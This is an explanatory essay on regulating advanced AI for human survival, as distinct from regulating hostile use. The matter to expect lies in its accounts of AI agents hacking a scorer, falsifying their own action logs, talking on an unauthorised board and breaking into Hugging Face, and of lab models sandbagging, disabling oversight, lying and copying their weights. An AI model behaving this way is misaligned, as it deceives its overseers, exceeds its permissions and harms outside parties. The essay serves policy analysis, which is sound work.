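# Regulating AI for long-term human survival, and how this differs from regulating hostile use

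## How advanced AI is built and how it could end human survival

Regulation of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has two aims that people often treat as one. The first is to stop anyone from using AI to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a weapon. The second, wider aim is to keep humanity alive and in charge of its own future, even if nobody who builds or uses AI intends harm. A survival-oriented rule, which serves this second aim, has to cover dangers that arise from the technology itself and from the way companies and states develop it. Judging such a rule therefore requires some knowledge of how AI is developed.

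### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write prose, produce computer code, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer, whereas older AI programs did a single job such as playing chess. Engineers build a neural network, a very large web of simple connected calculating units, and let it learn these abilities from examples instead of writing out instructions for them. The network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are numbers called weights, to reduce the error. The finished weights are stored in a file that is, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it.

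*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides AI development into stages. Workers first collect and clean large amounts of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. The developer then runs pre-training, in which the network works through billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, either graphics processing units, most of which Nvidia designs, or Google's tensor processing units. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In post-training, the developer refines the model on chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns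 a good mark from a person or an automatic checker.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they can use more computing power for those steps. Developers also add software that gives models a memory, a web browser and other tools. The result is an AI agent. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an agenda for safety research, defines an agent as AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

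Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations do it. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Other developers can use a cheaper method called distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, according to Bengio and colleagues. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to learn from, but it spreads capability quickly, even from models whose weights are secret.

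### Where law can take hold

The first point at which a state can regulate AI development is the supply of chips. Chips are physical, expensive and countable, so a state can control their sale or require the owners of large clusters to register. The next point is training. A law can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty or prohibition applies. For runs above the threshold, the law can require notice, safeguards or a licence before training begins, although nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do at that stage.

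The next stage is internal use, which outsiders tend to forget. A company can use a new model for its own work, including its AI research, long before any customer sees it. Bengio and colleagues note that the public and policymakers know especially little about systems at this stage. Rules that apply only once a model is sold do not cover this internal use.

A company can release a model by keeping the weights and selling access over the internet, which lets it watch for abuse and change or withdraw the model. It can also publish the weights (an "open-weight" release), but then people will copy them and no authority can recall the copies. The last chance to regulate comes when the system is in use. The law can set rules for the hospital, bank or grid operator that installs it, require reports of accidents, and make someone pay for damage.

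A regulator that steps in later knows more about the model but can undo less. A model's capability can also increase after a regulator has checked it, through better tools, further training or more computing power at the time of use, so a permission that made sense when it was granted may not make sense six months later.

### Existential catastrophe, superintelligence, misalignment

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an irreversible loss of humanity's control over its future. This is a much higher threshold than the one in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), which counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. Humanity could recover from ten million deaths but not from extinction, which explains most of what is unusual about the policies proposed to prevent it.

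"AGI" in that title stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Song and colleagues define it more strictly, as AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work. The difference between "nearly all" and "any" matters once a law bans superintelligence, and bills and laws differ on this point.

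Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this happens. First, the developer may reward a poor stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. The coin experiment shows that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its developers intend the right one.

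Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues argue that this can happen only if the systems are able to undermine control, they tend to use that ability, and people have deployed them where they have the chance to do so.

### One route to catastrophe

Suppose a company trains an agent to do AI research and rewards it for results that pass an automatic check. Training strengthens any behavior that passes the check, even if the agent used a trick instead of doing the work. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

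The company tests the model before using it, and the results look fine, but that may be because the model can tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told in the prompt that a high score would bring restrictions.

Next the company puts thousands of copies to work on its own research, with access to its code and chips, because its rivals are doing the same and human review is slow. Research speeds up, but the early gains may give people false reassurance. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that if human work is the only slow part of a project, halving that work only doubles the pace, which looks manageable, but cutting it to a hundredth makes the project a hundred times as fast. Each generation of models helps to build the next and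 may pass on the original flaw.

Eventually the systems do work that their overseers cannot check. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that some intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, help an agent achieve almost any goal. If they are right, a capable system with a mistaken goal would tend to acquire computing power, copy itself and resist shutdown, even if it had no hostility toward people. The computer scientist Yann LeCun disagrees, arguing that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless someone programs it in.

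Laboratory experiments have produced parts of this behaviour. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. One model also copied weights to new servers after the experimenters had presented those weights as its own. Telling models to reach a goal "at all costs" practically invites such conduct, so the study is better evidence that models can behave this way than that they are inclined to.

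In the last step, which cannot be tested in a laboratory, copies of the AI run in many countries, and power grids and payment systems depend on them. People discover the problem when they can no longer shut the systems down, or can do so only by causing ruinous damage. Humanity might then die out as a side effect, much as other species have when people cleared forests to build homes, or it might survive with no say in what happens. Any step in this sequence could fail to occur, and experts disagree sharply about how likely the whole sequence is.

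### How capable systems are in late 2026

Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends around the close of 2025, judged that agents could not yet work alone for the long stretches such a route requires. The best systems then completed half of the software tasks that take a person a little over two hours. That figure is already out of date. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its estimates are unreliable above that length. The tasks are well defined and have clear success criteria, and models usually do worse on messier real work.

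An accident in July 2026 is harder to discount. During a test of hacking skills, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not discover what had happened until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Humans regained control, so this was nowhere near an existential catastrophe, but it combined reward hacking, wide access and slow detection outside any laboratory exercise.

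### What "long-term" adds

Most safety rules deal with harms that a society can survive and learn from. Extinction is permanent, so the yearly risk has to stay low for as long as the technology exists. If the risk in each year is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The percentages below illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the actual risk.

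| Risk per year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 37% | about 0.004% |
| 0.1% | about 90% | about 37% |
| 0.01% | about 99% | about 90% |

A constant 1% yearly risk adds up to about a 63% chance over a century. For comparison, Sotala and Yampolskiy cite models of asteroid impact with a high-end estimate of one civilisation-threatening strike every hundred thousand years, or 0.001% a year.

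Temporary measures add little to the chance of survival unless people use the time to make what comes afterwards safer. Removing a 1% annual risk completely for ten years, for example, would raise the chance of surviving the century from 37% to only about 40%. If the risk instead began at 1% a year and halved every decade, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe would be about 86%. Whether the danger keeps shrinking therefore matters more than its level in any one year, and one company behaving carefully is not enough to shrink it. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that nearly all advanced systems must be safe, or something must stop the unsafe ones from doing great damage.

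### Where the policy idea came from

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. Neither proposed a law. Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002) made human extinction from any cause its own subject of study, and recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

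Proposals for regulating AI to protect human survival were scattered until Sotala (2013), in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, announced a survey of them, which he and Roman Yampolskiy published in a journal the following year. Among the writers they surveyed, the American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson proposed a treaty requiring states to regulate, or temporarily prohibit, a line of research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern". John McGinnis opposed regulation and wanted public funding for safety research instead.

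Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation but were not confident about what form it should take. They noted that nobody could define AGI precisely enough for a statute, and that one country's refusal to join might undo the efforts of all the others. They also cited writers who thought AGI would need far less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and so be easy to hide. At the frontier, at least, a training run now fills enormous data centres, which makes it harder to hide than those writers expected. Mainstream academics did not take the danger seriously at the time, and Sotala and Yampolskiy expected no AGI regulation soon.

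In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of AI experts and public figures, that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no account of how extinction would happen and no proposed rule, so someone worried about terrorists with engineered viruses could sign it as readily as someone worried about AI escaping human control. That November, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now has a separate section on loss-of-control risk assessment.

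## Telling hostile use from loss of control and from structural harm

The 2023 statement named extinction as an outcome but didn't give a cause. A law has to address the cause, since it must require somebody to act differently. Writers on AI policy mostly sort the causes into hostile use, loss of control and structural harm.

Hostile use, also called misuse or malicious use, is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, such as a criminal who has a model write software to lock up a hospital's records. Loss of control, the danger described earlier, would include an agent that copied itself across the internet and that nobody could remove. Structural harm arises from competition or incentives, without anyone intending it or any single system malfunctioning. Suppose two rival armies each let AI systems return fire without waiting for an officer, because the other side might do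 so first. Even if every system worked, a border skirmish could within minutes become a war that neither government wanted.

"Hostile use" and "structural harm" describe how a harm comes about, while "loss of control" describes the resulting situation. A loss of control can therefore result from a hostile person's actions or from competition. Much of the difficulty in classifying real cases comes from this overlap.

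### How others have sorted the harms

In 2019 most writers divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies aimed at the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They added a third perspective, structure, and illustrated it with the railways of 1914. One well-known reading, which historians still dispute, is that interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On this reading, the timetables helped a crisis grow into a world war even though nobody misused the trains and they ran as designed.

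Their essay also offers a practical test for structural risk, which is to imagine one person behaving differently and see whether the danger falls much. If a malicious user gives up, the danger from that user is gone, and a more careful engineer may prevent an accident. But one cautious general in 1914 would not have changed the timetables, so much of the danger would have remained.

AI can change the pressures people act under, and those pressures can affect how safely AI is built. AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence by making hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, which would push even defensive governments to strike early in a crisis, perhaps with no AI involved in the fighting. Competitive pressure can also produce what looks like a plain accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, investigators found that it had detected the victim in time to brake, but that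 engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system.

Bengio and colleagues use a similar scheme of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and acknowledge that the categories overlap and leave things out. Their malfunctions include everyday failures, such as invented facts and faulty code, and active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. They do not include passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control fades. Their "systemic risks" come from the spread of AI across society, and include lost jobs and weakened human judgement. These are close to structural harm, but Bengio and colleagues put less weight on competition. EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale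 harm from general-purpose models, including loss of control.

A scheme built on causes is no help in telling a nuisance from a catastrophe. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore grade loss of control by how bad it is and how hard it is to stop:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
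- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

The grades came out of a survey of 130 works, which found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. The survey plotted those 12, then set the upper limit of the lowest grade, deviation, using a figure from the US Department of Homeland Security. In 2011, the department used $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation, to decide when a cyberattack on data counts as a national event. The least costly of the 12 scenarios came to about $30 billion, so all of them were more severe than a deviation.

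Financial cost is a poor measure of threats to human survival. Stix and colleagues wanted to measure severity and persistence separately, but they lacked the data and used the same cost estimate for both. An AI system that quietly copied itself to places where nobody could find it might cost nothing for a year, so it would count as a deviation even though it would be nearly impossible to reverse. The grades also leave out human disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues set aside as too uncertain, so they don't cover existential catastrophes in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

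### Two questions

None of these schemes includes a procedure for classifying new cases, but two tests can sort most of them. If the harm would disappear if every user meant well, it is hostile use. If it would remain, but would disappear if every system also did what its operator intended, it is loss of control. Harm that would remain even then is structural.

| Would the harm remain if every user meant well? | Would it remain if every system did what its operator intended? | Kind of harm |
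|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | Hostile use |
| Yes | No | Malfunction, which amounts to loss of control if people have no clear way to regain control |
| Yes | Yes | Structural harm |

Lawyers call this a "but-for" test, which identifies a cause by considering whether the harm would have happened without it. The second row covers misalignment and what Stix and colleagues call pure malfunctions, which are breakdowns that involve no mistaken aim.

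A "user" here is anyone who directs a system, including the company that built it. A user is best described as meaning well if he or she is trying neither to hurt other people nor to take away their control. Good motives alone are not enough. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone might instruct an AI system to escape human control in the sincere belief that humans should have less of it, or out of attachment to the system. If good motives were enough and the system obeyed, the answer to both questions would be yes, and one person's deliberate act would count as structural harm. A system does what its operator intended only if it has no effect of its own that the operator would have forbidden.

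### Bostrom's imaginary inventions

Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives cases that are easier to tell apart than real ones. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. He describes four types of black ball.

In "easy nukes", anyone can build a bomb of nuclear strength from common materials. Among billions of people, a few will want to, and they would destroy cities. Without ill will there would be no harm, so this is hostile use. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the Earth. The physicists meant well, but their equipment had an effect they would have forbidden, so this case belongs with malfunctions. The nearest equivalent in AI is a company that unknowingly trains a misaligned system. In "worse global warming",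 ordinary emissions, each harmless alone, add up to catastrophe. This harm requires neither ill will nor a malfunction, so it is structural.

The remaining type, "safe first strike", fits less well. Each of two powers can destroy the other without fear of retaliation if it strikes first. Both would prefer peace, but each has reason to strike first because it knows the other does too. The attack is deliberate killing, so it counts as hostile use under the first question. But replacing one of the leaders with a gentler person would leave the pressure on both sides much the same, which makes the danger structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criterion. The structural label is more useful because a law against malicious leaders would not help.

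### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can break into software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI left off many of the safeguards it applies to its public products because it wanted to see what the models could do. The fullest accounts of what followed are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

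The behaviour had started in training two months earlier, when agents found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much it mattered. They repaired the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests went ahead.

On 8 July the agents set up a new message board. Many of the agents using it had tasks that were impossible as set, and 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. But they had also read a published description of the test, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the answer. METR concluded that most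 of their joint effort went into fooling the scorer, and that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions online. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how answers were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Then they returned to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI investigated only after a security alert on 19 July.

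Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and stayed out of it. Another wrote that it should not touch outside systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO". In over 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only in small trials. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". This is only limited reassurance, because investigators depend on the same transcripts that the agents were learning to falsify.

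METR's evidence also has limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential material, although METR says the report notes any important removals. The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they left much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Both questions have fairly clear answers here. OpenAI's staff wanted to measure a danger and did not want to harm Hugging Face, so the harm can occur even when every user means well. The attack would not have happened if the agents had stayed where OpenAI meant them to stay, so it was a malfunction, specifically misalignment. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent either, but this does not change the classification, because the first question is about people's intent.

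However, OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, so only the target was unintended. How far the agents strayed also depends on their exact instructions, and OpenAI's technical report leaves out the prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the answer to the second question.

The other complication is that the test has no row for people who mean well but take too little care. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, and that running the models with the settings of its public product can cut their tendency to attack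 infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI made both claims with hindsight, and METR did not examine the safeguards. If the claims are even roughly right, the attack required a human decision as well as the models' behaviour.

### Terrorists, company leaders and thieves

Suppose a terrorist releases an AI agent to black out a city, and the agent then escapes his control. It spreads to other countries, ignores his order to stop and does far more damage than he wanted. A well-meaning user would not have released the agent, so the test ends at the first question and classifies the case as hostile use. That is right for the blackout but misleading for the wider damage. The answer to the second question would also be no, because an obedient agent would have stopped at the city. The wider damage required both a hostile person and a misaligned system, so preventing either would have prevented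 it.

Even this assumes that the terrorist was the only person likely to set the agent loose. If the same model would have escaped an ordinary customer's control a month later, stopping the terrorist would only have delayed the escape by a month. A government that treated the case as terrorism would focus on finding terrorists and might leave the model on sale.

In the third case, the leaders of an AI company use their own model to seize power. They might direct it to break into rivals' networks, blackmail officials and take over the systems a government needs to respond. The model does everything they ask. This is hostile use even if the leaders are convinced they would rule well, because they are trying to take control away from everyone else. It could also be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever remove them.

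Most measures against hostile use would not help if the hostile users run the AI company. A company can screen its customers, block dangerous requests and guard its weights against outsiders, but the people running it can switch those protections off. Better alignment could make things worse if it means only obedience to the operator. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, and a perfectly obedient model would never refuse. A rule has to limit what the people in charge of a model can do with it, including inside the company and before any release.

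Stolen weights, the fourth case, are hard to classify because the theft itself is not yet any of the three harms. If a criminal gang uses the weights for fraud or sabotage, that is hostile use. If a foreign laboratory steals them to catch up, runs the model with weaker safeguards and the model escapes, that is loss of control, because the laboratory did not intend the harm. If the theft frightens the original developer into cutting its safety testing to stay ahead, the harm is structural. An AI system might also copy its own weights out of the company, with no human thief involved. The test can classify only what happens after the theft. Legislators do not have to decide in advance which of these routes is most likely, because securing the weights reduces the danger on all of them.

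### Handing over decisions under pressure

Firms and governments may also give more decisions to AI because their competitors do. If one bank lets AI approve loans because human review is slow, and its rivals follow, a bank that keeps its human reviewers loses business. Armies face even stronger pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". An adversary could reason the same way about the United States.

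The harm is structural if people end up unable to take decisions back from AI systems even though every user meant well and every system did what its operator wanted. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, as distinct from the active kind. It can happen even while every bank and army can still switch off its own systems, because any that does so alone will lose out to its competitors. Any remedy therefore has to bind all the competitors together.

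The same history can also lead to a catastrophe that belongs in a different row of the table. Apollo Research's short version of the report, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), describes a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and authority that a single malfunction could set off a bounded or strict loss of control. People can reach that state by their own choices, perhaps because they underestimate the risk or want short-term gains. If one of the systems then fails, the answer to the second question changes to no, and the catastrophe counts as a malfunction. Yet competition put the system where its failure could be catastrophic, much as it led Uber's engineers to switch off the brake, and repairing the faulty model would leave the next one in the same position.

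### What the mixed cases mean for law

The label matters most where a statute attaches duties to it, and the legal definitions of loss of control that Stix and colleagues compare differ widely. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A 2025 bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes operating beyond the intended scope and subverting oversight. The Hugging Face attack fits both definitions. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or that there be no clear way to do it. The attack does not meet this definition, because OpenAI regained control.

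Both definitions have drawbacks. As Stix and colleagues observe, the EU wording could cover a model that merely cheats on a test, or the coding agent that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. If regulators receive thousands of such reports, they may stop taking the term seriously. The narrower definition avoids this, but a duty that depended on it would begin only after control was lost. Apollo Research proposes separate obligations for each of its three grades, which seems right as long as the law does not copy the $1.4 billion threshold. A legislator concerned with survival would do better to judge an event by how hard it was to stop, regardless of what it cost.

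Timing is a further difficulty. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. In between, Hugging Face and the public could not have answered either question, and a criminal directing several hundred agents might have caused much the same damage. A duty to report "misuse" or "loss of control" would have been hard to apply in those four days, when a warning was most useful. The duty should therefore depend on what has visibly happened, such as an AI system entering computers without permission, and leave the cause for later. METR has called for independent investigations that trace such behaviour back to training, and according to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

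Carelessness also needs its own rule. A law that punished only people who intend harm would not apply to OpenAI's tests in July, since nobody at the company wanted the attack. If the law dealt only with the model's defects, it would not cover the decisions to run the model with weaker safeguards and to continue after the first warnings.

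## Rules aimed only at hostile use

Many rules for AI deal only with people who intend harm, not with careless companies or faulty models. The usual reason is that a few such people are enough to cause catastrophic harm, which is also the idea behind Bostrom's "easy nukes". *Risks from AI Overview Summary* applies this reasoning to AI, and its first example is an assistant that gives a non-expert the designs and directions for a biological weapon.

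Under a regime against hostile use, developers or officials identify a dangerous capability, restrict who can use it, watch for abuse, prosecute offenders, and strengthen potential targets. The dangerous capability is nearly always the ability to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or with breaking into computers.

### Identifying a dangerous capability

The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit, describes an early example. A toxicology company studied how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI, as part of an initiative at a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The company found that the same kind of software could also design toxic chemicals.

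Once a test has found a capability, a rule can require safeguards for it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (September 2024) describes this as a commitment that if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place. The paper judged that even the most powerful models could not yet pose catastrophic risks of this kind. Two years later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had placed its model GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the top level of its own scale for cyber capability.

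Testers usually measure the danger as uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. If a chemistry student has a 1% chance of making a nerve agent using textbooks and the internet, and a 10% chance with a model's help, the uplift is nine percentage points. A model that only repeats what is in the library provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

Another list from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) includes helping a moderately resourced state deploy far more damaging chemical or biological weapons, and finding valuable software flaws much faster. It also includes automating AI research, which can be dangerous even without a hostile user and which rules against hostile use usually leave out.

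### Restricting and watching users

The cheapest restriction is refusal training, in which the developer trains a model to decline dangerous requests, but it is easy to defeat. Users can sometimes get round it with a cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak, and anyone who has the weights can remove it with a little more training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, argued in a letter to the US Senate that a regulator should treat a model with published weights as if it had no refusal training (MIRI, 2024). MIRI also recommended monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, while warning that monitoring is imperfect. Monitoring lets a company block a request or close an account, but only if the model runs on computers the company controls.

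Customer checks work like the identity checks at a bank. Suppliers of chips and rented computing power can ask who is buying, who really owns the buyer and where the buyer will use the product. These checks make it harder for a hostile group to train its own model without safeguards.

With tiered access, a developer gives the public a restricted version of a model and gives vetted users more of its capabilities. OpenAI's public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. A complete ban would be simpler, but it would also deny these capabilities to security engineers, who need them to find and repair flaws. Tiered access depends on reliable vetting and on nobody stealing a vetted user's account.

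### Screening DNA orders and prosecuting offenders

Some controls, such as screening DNA orders, work even if every restriction on the model has failed. Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code needs the DNA, and most laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens compares each order with sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a match, it asks the customer to show a legitimate reason for the order.

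Screening DNA orders works whether the customer got the plan from a model without safeguards or without using a model. But some companies do not screen, laboratories can buy their own machines for making DNA, and protein-design software can generate altered sequences that no longer resemble any on the list of dangerous ones.

Criminal law comes last, and it needs few new offences. A person who breaks into a hospital's network commits the same crime with an AI agent as without one. Prosecution can deter a fraudster who fears prison, but it is much less useful against a terrorist who expects to die in the attack or a hacker whose own government protects him.

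### Building the defences first

Bostrom's advice to speed up protective technologies applies fairly directly here. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. If the engineers who run a power grid have it a month before anyone else, they can repair the flaws it finds. A month may not be enough, though, because finding a flaw can take minutes, while installing the repair on thousands of old machines takes much longer.

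The equivalents in biology are faster vaccine production, cleaner indoor air and systems that detect new diseases early. Private companies have little reason to pay for these in full because most of the benefit goes to other people, so the case for public money is strong. They would also help against natural epidemics, so the money would be well spent even if fears about AI proved exaggerated.

### Executive Order 14409

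President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order applies most of these steps to a single danger, cyberattack.

Much of the order concerns defence. Federal agencies must prioritise protecting their own networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury must lead a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. The order also prioritises prosecuting people who use AI for computer break-ins and related crimes.

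The order tests models with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret networks, decides how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark is secret, it is harder for a developer to train a model to the test, but outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible.

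A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. Earlier drafts set the government's access at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

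All of this is voluntary, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that Trump could not have created such a system without a statute authorising it, so he gave up little with this clause. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights sees the benchmark as the more important part, since a future mandatory system would need a way to measure whether a model has become dangerous.

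The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. It adds that the order provides no new money, and that storing sensitive model details and data on cyber threats in one place might attract attackers.

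Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave to large companies. The NSA's deputy director has said that the agency wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies are taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

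The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. Two events in June make this believable. OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to users the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government also barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Both events came before the framework was finished, so they are better evidence of officials' willingness to press companies than of what the framework contains.

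### The Romney framework and MIRI's objection

Two years earlier, four senators had proposed something stricter. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), which would have given a federal body authority over three stages of a frontier model's life:

- **Hardware.** Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would vet their customers and report large purchases.
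- **Development.** Developers would notify the federal body before starting a training run above 10²⁶ operations, build in safeguards and protect the model from theft.
- **Release.** Developers would need a licence. A low-risk model could qualify for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

The safeguards and the licence addressed only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. In the senators' announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Romney described the aim as "preventing foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing advanced AI".

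In a letter dated 17 May 2024, MIRI called the framework "an excellent first step" and asked the senators to broaden it. It was worried about what it called model autonomy, meaning harmful behaviour that comes from the system itself. Its examples included a model that attacks computers to get more resources, copies its own weights elsewhere or manipulates its operators. This behaviour can occur even when the user is well-intentioned and well-informed, so checking users will not prevent it.

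MIRI wanted models tested during development as well as before release, because a model that misbehaves on its own can do so during training or while the company is using it internally. A test just before release may be early enough to guard against hostile customers, who can't do anything with a model until they have access to it.

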